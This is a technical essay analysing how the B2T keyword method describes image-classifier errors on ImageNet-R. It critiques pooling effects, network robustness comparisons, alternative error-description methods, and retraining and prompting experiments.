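The ten keywords overlap, so they aren't ten separate findings. An image captioned "hand drawn vector illustration of a flamingo" would count towards "hand drawn", "vector illustration" and "illustration". Kim and colleagues also mention "vector art" as a keyword for ImageNet-R. It isn't among these ten, but their lists for two other networks include "vector art illustration".

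Strictly speaking, vector art consists of shapes that a computer stores as mathematical descriptions instead of pixels. ClipCap's input is only pixels, so the word "vector" in a caption doesn't show how the artist stored the original. ClipCap probably produces the word for pictures with flat colours and clean edges because websites describe such pictures that way.

Kim and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on ImageNet-C, and the results show that a keyword can describe an image's appearance without naming the cause of the error. For artificial snow, the keywords were "snow" and "rain", which are accurate enough. For artificial frost, they were "window" and "glass". The frosted images looked like pictures taken through an icy pane, though there was no window in front of the objects.

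Kim and colleagues also tried describing the network instead of the images. For each rendition that a ResNet-152 misclassified, they used gradients to find the unit with the strongest influence on the loss. They then used MILAN to describe in words what that unit responds to, and its descriptions included "dots" and "edge". These are closer to the local patterns in the debate over texture and shape than "illustration" is, but they present the approach only as an idea for future work and report no scores or accuracies for the descriptions.

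## Does naming the style explain the errors or help to correct them?

B2T's keywords for ImageNet-R, such as "illustration" and "tattoo", describe errors from a pool that was half renditions and half photographs. In such a pool, any word that fits renditions better than photographs gets a high score, even if the classifier misclassifies every style of rendition equally often.

### How the pool affects the scores

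ResNet-50's accuracy of 52.8% on the pool of photographs and renditions in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* implies an accuracy of about 29.5% on the renditions alone. This estimate could be off by a point or two, depending on which photographs Kim and colleagues sampled, but it is plausible. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) measured a similar accuracy on ImageNet-R, 27.34%, for a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe and apparently choosing among all 1,000 classes.

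The inferred accuracy implies roughly these numbers of images:

| | Classified correctly | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2,285 | 715 |
| Renditions | 885 | 2,115 |
| Renditions as a share of the column | 28% | 75% |

Suppose that CLIP's similarity to some word is higher for renditions than for photographs by an average of d, and that within each kind of image the word has nothing to do with the errors. The keyword score, which is the difference between the average similarities for errors and for correct answers, is then

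score = (0.75 − 0.28) · d = 0.47d

"Illustration" scored 1.09, so a d of 2.3 would account for the whole score. On the scale that Kim and colleagues seem to have used, a d of 2.3 is a difference of only 0.023 between the average cosines. They don't report the similarities for renditions and photographs separately, so we can't tell how much of each score comes from the pooling. Running B2T on the renditions alone would solve this problem, because a word would then pass only if it fitted the misclassified renditions better than the correctly classified ones.

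### Which styles are harder than the average rendition?

ResNet-50's accuracy for all ten keywords is far below the pool's 52.8%, but closer to the 29.5% inferred for renditions in general. It was right on 29.2% of the images captioned "drawing" and the same share of those captioned "white vector illustration", so these groups are about as hard as the average rendition. Accuracy is slightly or moderately below that average for "vector illustration" (26.1%), "step by step" (25.8%) and "digital art" (23.2%), and is 19% to 21% for "illustration", "hand drawn" and "hand drawn illustration". Only "sketch" (16.2%) and "tattoo" (12.2%) are far below the average.

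Some of these groups may be harder than they appear, because a photograph's caption can contain the word "drawing". If a tenth of the "drawing" group were photographs of ordinary difficulty, ResNet-50's accuracy on the rest would be 24% rather than 29.2%.

The mix of objects could also differ between groups. People probably get more tattoos of scorpions than of cheeseburgers, so the low accuracy on tattoos may partly reflect which classes they show. *Beyond calibration*, which compared only images that were classified with equal confidence, also found tattoos harder than average but sketches easier.

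Across the ten keywords, the correlation between score and accuracy is −0.07, so higher scores don't go with lower accuracy. Ten overlapping keywords can't give a precise estimate, and all ten have positive scores, which makes any relationship harder to see. Still, the result is far from the −0.95 that Kim and colleagues report for Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds.

The correlation of −0.95 is weaker support for the keyword score than it first seems. To get it, Kim and colleagues measured performance by how well an image's similarity to the keyword separates correct answers from errors. The keyword score compares the same similarities for the same two groups of images, so the two measures would agree closely on almost any dataset. Kim and colleagues also list the accuracy on images whose captions contain each of 20 waterbird keywords. If those accuracies are used to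 measure performance instead, the correlation is only −0.06, or −0.40 without two keywords whose 0% accuracy probably comes from very few images.

B2T identified the kind of shift without being told what it was. Although half of the pool was ordinary photographs, the method produced "illustration", "sketch" and "tattoo" rather than names of objects or places. Someone with a large, unsorted collection of errors could use it to discover that drawings are a problem. But its scores don't rank the styles by difficulty, so they are a poor guide to where the classifier most needs improvement.

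### Do the keywords show which network is more robust?

Kim and colleagues also used keywords to compare four vision transformers on ImageNet-R. One had ordinary training with labels, and one was a CLIP model. The other two, DINO and MAE, first learned without labels. DINO learned by matching altered views of the same image, and MAE by filling in hidden parts of images. The table shows the scores of keywords that appear in at least two of the lists.

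| Keyword | Ordinary training | DINO | MAE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tattoo | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.45 | 0.48 |
| drawing | 1.61 | not listed | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| vector illustration | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.20 | not listed |
| white vector illustration | 1.22 | 1.70 | 1.31 | not listed |
| art | not listed | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| digital art | 0.31 | 0.90 | not listed | not listed |

The first column of scores is doubtful because it comes from a list that Kim and colleagues also attribute to ResNet-50. If the list belongs to ResNet-50, the comparison has no result for a transformer with ordinary training.

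CLIP's list is clearly different from the others. Its top keyword is "dog", at 0.64, and its ten scores average 0.45, compared with 1.56 for DINO and 1.24 for MAE. "Dog" is a reasonable result for a network already trained on many renditions, since similar breeds remain hard to tell apart. However, Kim and colleagues computed the scores with another, larger CLIP model. If both models make errors on the same images, the scores could not fully reflect what CLIP's errors have in common.

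The low scores for style words also follow from the makeup of the pool, which is half renditions and half photographs. If a network classified both equally well, renditions would make up half of its errors and half of its correct answers, and a word that only marks an image as a rendition would score zero. The scores therefore indirectly measure the gap between a network's accuracy on photographs and on renditions. Kim and colleagues had the labels for both kinds of image and could have reported that gap directly.

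Kim and colleagues conclude that MAE is more robust than either DINO or ordinary training. The conclusion about DINO is reasonable, since every keyword on both lists scored higher for DINO. Even if the doubtful list is correct, there is only weak evidence that MAE is more robust than ordinary training. MAE scored lower on "drawing" and "vector illustration" but higher on "tattoo" and "white vector illustration", and its ten scores have a slightly higher average (1.24 against 1.19).

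Dünkel and colleagues found the opposite order for DINO and MAE. They measured how much accuracy each network lost on generated images as a style or bad weather became more pronounced, relative to AlexNet's loss. The relative loss was 0.73 for MAE and 0.64 for DINO, but that DINO network had all its weights adjusted for classification. For another version, in which training apparently adjusted only the last layer, the relative loss was 0.85. Kim and colleagues don't say which version of DINO they used, so the two studies may not conflict.

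### Other methods of describing errors

Domino and Failure Direction, two earlier methods, start from the vectors that CLIP computes for images. As Kim and colleagues describe them, Domino clusters these vectors to find groups of images on which the classifier does badly. Failure Direction fits a straight boundary between the vectors of correctly and incorrectly classified images, and the direction across that boundary represents the errors. Both then find the closest match in a prewritten list of words, so they can produce "tattoo" only if the list contains it.

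Kim and colleagues compared these methods with B2T on photographs of celebrities and on Waterbirds, not on renditions. B2T was better at identifying images from the groups that the classifier tends to get wrong, such as blond men.

*Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that takes its words from captions, as B2T does, but chooses different images. For each class, it combines images that the classifier assigned there correctly with images assigned there wrongly. A large captioning model describes them, and a program keeps the words that recur. The method turns the captions into vectors, averages them for each class, and subtracts the average over all classes. It then ranks the words by their similarity to the result.

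The subtraction could be a problem for renditions because it removes whatever all the classes have in common, which the method treats as part of the task rather than a bias. If every class had a similar share of drawings, the word "drawing" would largely disappear, remaining mainly for classes that attract drawings of many different objects, such as "comic book". Ciranni and colleagues tested the method on sets of photographs, including Waterbirds and ImageNet-A, so this remains a prediction.

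VisDiff is the only one of these alternatives with a test on ImageNet-R. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, designed it to describe how any two sets of images differ:

1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes 20 images from each set.
2. GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences in its own words. The program repeats these two steps with other samples.
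3. CLIP checks each proposal against all the images in both sets, and a statistical test removes proposals that don't separate them reliably.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 14 ImageNet-R styles, comparing 500 images in each style with 500 ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. The right answer was the name of the style. GPT-4 graded the proposals, giving half marks for a partial match. Across these 14 comparisons and 23 similar ones with generated images, VisDiff averaged 0.78 out of 1 for its first proposal and 0.96 for the best of its first five. The group doesn't give a separate figure for ImageNet-R.

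This shows that captions and CLIP can usually name a style when the two sets differ cleanly. The sets in B2T's pool are more mixed, since renditions make up 75% of the errors and 28% of the correct answers. But VisDiff still worked on a similar mixture. On 50 of its hardest comparisons, none of them from ImageNet-R, swapping 30% of the images between the two sets lowered the accuracy of its first proposal only from 63% to 49%.

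Naming the difference between two sets of images doesn't explain a classifier's errors, however. To study errors with VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet photographs. They compared images that both a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 misclassified with images that the networks got right, and one of the two leading descriptions of the difference was "people interacting with objects".

They then tested this description separately, which B2T's experiments on ImageNet-R did not do. They used an object detector to find the photographs that contained people, then compared accuracy on classes that had about as many photographs with people as without. ResNet-50 scored 67.2% with people and 70.0% without, so a description can rank first and still account for only a small part of the errors.

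*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, September 2026) predicts when CLIP's answers are wrong, without captions. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's internal values as a much longer list of 49,152 numbers, most of them zero. Each number may correspond to a recognisable concept. A second network makes the prediction from the 300 largest numbers.

When CLIP made errors, concepts specific to a class became weaker, and ambiguous or style-related ones became stronger. This fits the idea that style can displace evidence about the object. But the experiments used photographs, some altered with noise, blur or adversarial attacks, and covered only CLIP and a similar model, so they can't show how a photo-trained ResNet-50 processes a drawing.

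### Retraining and prompting with the keywords

Kim and colleagues also tried to correct the errors that B2T describes. In one experiment, they used CLIP and the keywords to sort the training images into groups such as "blond men", then retrained the classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss, whereas ordinary training lowers the average loss over all images. In another experiment, they added the keywords to CLIP's prompts, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest", and classified images using the average vector of each class's prompts.

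The table gives accuracy in percent on the worst group and on average.

| Method | CelebA, worst | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 47.7 | 94.9 | 62.6 | 97.3 |
| ResNet-50, DRO with B2T's groups | 90.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| ResNet-50, DRO with the dataset's groups | 90.0 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 |
| CLIP, plain prompts | 76.2 | 85.2 | 50.3 | 72.7 |
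| CLIP, the dataset's group names added | 76.7 | 87.0 | 53.7 | 78.0 |
| CLIP, keywords with positive scores added | 80.0 | 87.2 | 61.7 | 76.9 |
| CLIP, keywords with negative scores added | 72.9 | 88.0 | 45.4 | 70.8 |

(CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs used for the blond-hair classifier.)

The keywords clearly helped here. Retraining with B2T's groups worked about as well as retraining with the group labels that came with the datasets. Keywords with positive scores improved CLIP's performance on the worst group, and those with negative scores made it worse. So the score separates helpful keywords from unhelpful ones, even if it doesn't rank the helpful ones reliably.

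None of these experiments used ImageNet-R, and the retraining method is unlikely to work on it. DRO can give more weight to a neglected group only if the training set contains that group. Waterbirds includes some waterbirds on land, but estimates by Mayilvahanan and colleagues imply that ImageNet's training set averages only about 5 to 15 renditions per class, concentrated in a few classes.

In another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, keywords helped less when a group was rarer. They retrained a classifier to tell cats from dogs when most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. When the exceptions had a weight of 12% in the training data, DRO with keywords raised accuracy on the worst group from 50.0% to 74.5%. At a weight of 1%, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 51.6%. DRO with the true labels reached just 52.6% in that case, so more accurate keywords would not have helped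 much.

For ImageNet-R, the keywords would be more useful for deciding which images to collect. A developer who learns from them that a classifier does poorly on tattoos and sketches can add labelled examples of both to the training set. The improvement would then come from the new images, and the developer could have identified the same weak styles using ImageNet-R's own style labels.

### Style words in CLIP's prompts

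CLIP is easier to adjust, because changing a prompt requires no training. A user could replace "a photo of a lighthouse" with "a sketch of a lighthouse" or "a tattoo of a lighthouse". OpenAI's published set of 80 prompt templates for ImageNet includes both wordings. There seems to be no published measurement of how the style words alone affect accuracy on ImageNet-R. A score from all 80 templates together can't isolate their effect, because many of the templates don't name a style and averaging many prompts may itself improve accuracy.

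It isn't obvious that the style words would help. Let x be the vector of an image and tₖ the vector of the plain sentence for class k. Suppose that the word "sketch" simply adds the same vector v to every class's sentence. The similarity to class k then becomes, apart from a correction for the vectors' lengths,

x · (tₖ + v) = x · tₖ + x · v

The second term is the same for every class, so it doesn't change which class scores highest. Style words can help only if they change the classes' vectors in different ways, for instance by bringing "a sketch of a lighthouse" closer to the features artists usually draw in lighthouses. The background words on Waterbirds must have had some effect of this kind, since they raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 points.

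A fair test would give the same CLIP model three equally large sets of sentences: one about photographs, one with style words and one with unrelated words. It would report accuracy separately for each style, since "a tattoo of a" may raise accuracy on tattoos and lower it on toys.

### Style words as instructions to a generator

Style words have also improved accuracy on ImageNet-R as prompts for an image generator. Dünkel and colleagues used words such as "cartoon style", "plush toy style" and "style of a tattoo" to produce images of ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of these images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R but fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on ordinary ImageNet images.

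The gain is substantial, but it can't all be due to the words, because Stable Diffusion had learned from web images that include renditions. The group had also chosen eight styles with ImageNet-R in mind, while the other six kinds of generated image showed bad weather. They did not report a comparison with generated images in a plain photographic style, which would have shown how much the styles contributed.

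### The same object in several styles

A keyword describes what a group of errors has in common. To show that the style causes the errors, an experiment has to change the style and keep the object the same. The resulting images, which *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) calls counterfactual examples, show the desired change but still contain the object as it appears in the training data.

The main experiment in *CNS-Bench* comes close to this. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and each of 14 styles and weather conditions, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for the generator. As the strength of these weights increases, a photographic-looking fox, for example, gradually becomes a cartoon fox. All images in a series start from the same random noise, and the extra weights are inactive during the first quarter of the generation process, when the layout forms. The object therefore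 keeps roughly the same shape and position. After filtering out images that no longer showed the right object, the group had a total of 192,168 images across six strengths.

Averaged over all 14 changes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% with no change to 72% at the greatest strength, while one CLIP model's fell from 87% to 81%. With the cartoon style, the networks often failed abruptly at a middle strength. The group suggests that the networks may switch to the class "comic book" at that point, which would be an error about the medium rather than the object. With paintings, the ranking of the networks changed as the style became stronger.

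An accuracy of 72% is far higher than the 27% to 30% that ResNet-50 gets on ImageNet-R with 1,000 classes. One possible reason is that real artists also change an object's shape and viewpoint, which the generator largely preserved. Dünkel and colleagues show examples of such changes in ImageNet-R and treat them as a confounding factor. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 72% includes fog and snow, the filter may have removed some hard images, and people could clearly identify the intended change in only 84% of the images they checked at the greatest strength. The generator may change other things along with the style, so some failures may not be due to the style.

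Drawings by real artists would avoid the generator's biases. The experiment by Singer and colleagues, with photographs and drawings of the same 42 objects, had this advantage, but it covered only two kinds of drawing. A fuller version would have artists depict the same lighthouse, and many other objects, as a sketch, a painting, a tattoo and a toy. For each class, the effect of style s would be

effect(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ [r(i, photograph) − r(i, s)]

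where n is the number of objects, and r is 1 if the classifier is right about object i in that medium and 0 if it is wrong. Differences in which objects people choose to draw could not affect the result.

The label "tattoo" covers several properties at once. A photographed tattoo has dark outlines, few colours and simplified parts, and it is on skin, often with an arm or a back visible. To separate these properties, artists could put the same design on paper and on skin, or add fur texture while keeping the outlines. If ResNet-50 recognised a scorpion on paper but not on an arm, the cause would be the arm rather than the drawing. If it failed on both but succeeded once the artist restored the details of the legs and claws, the simplified parts would be the more likely cause.
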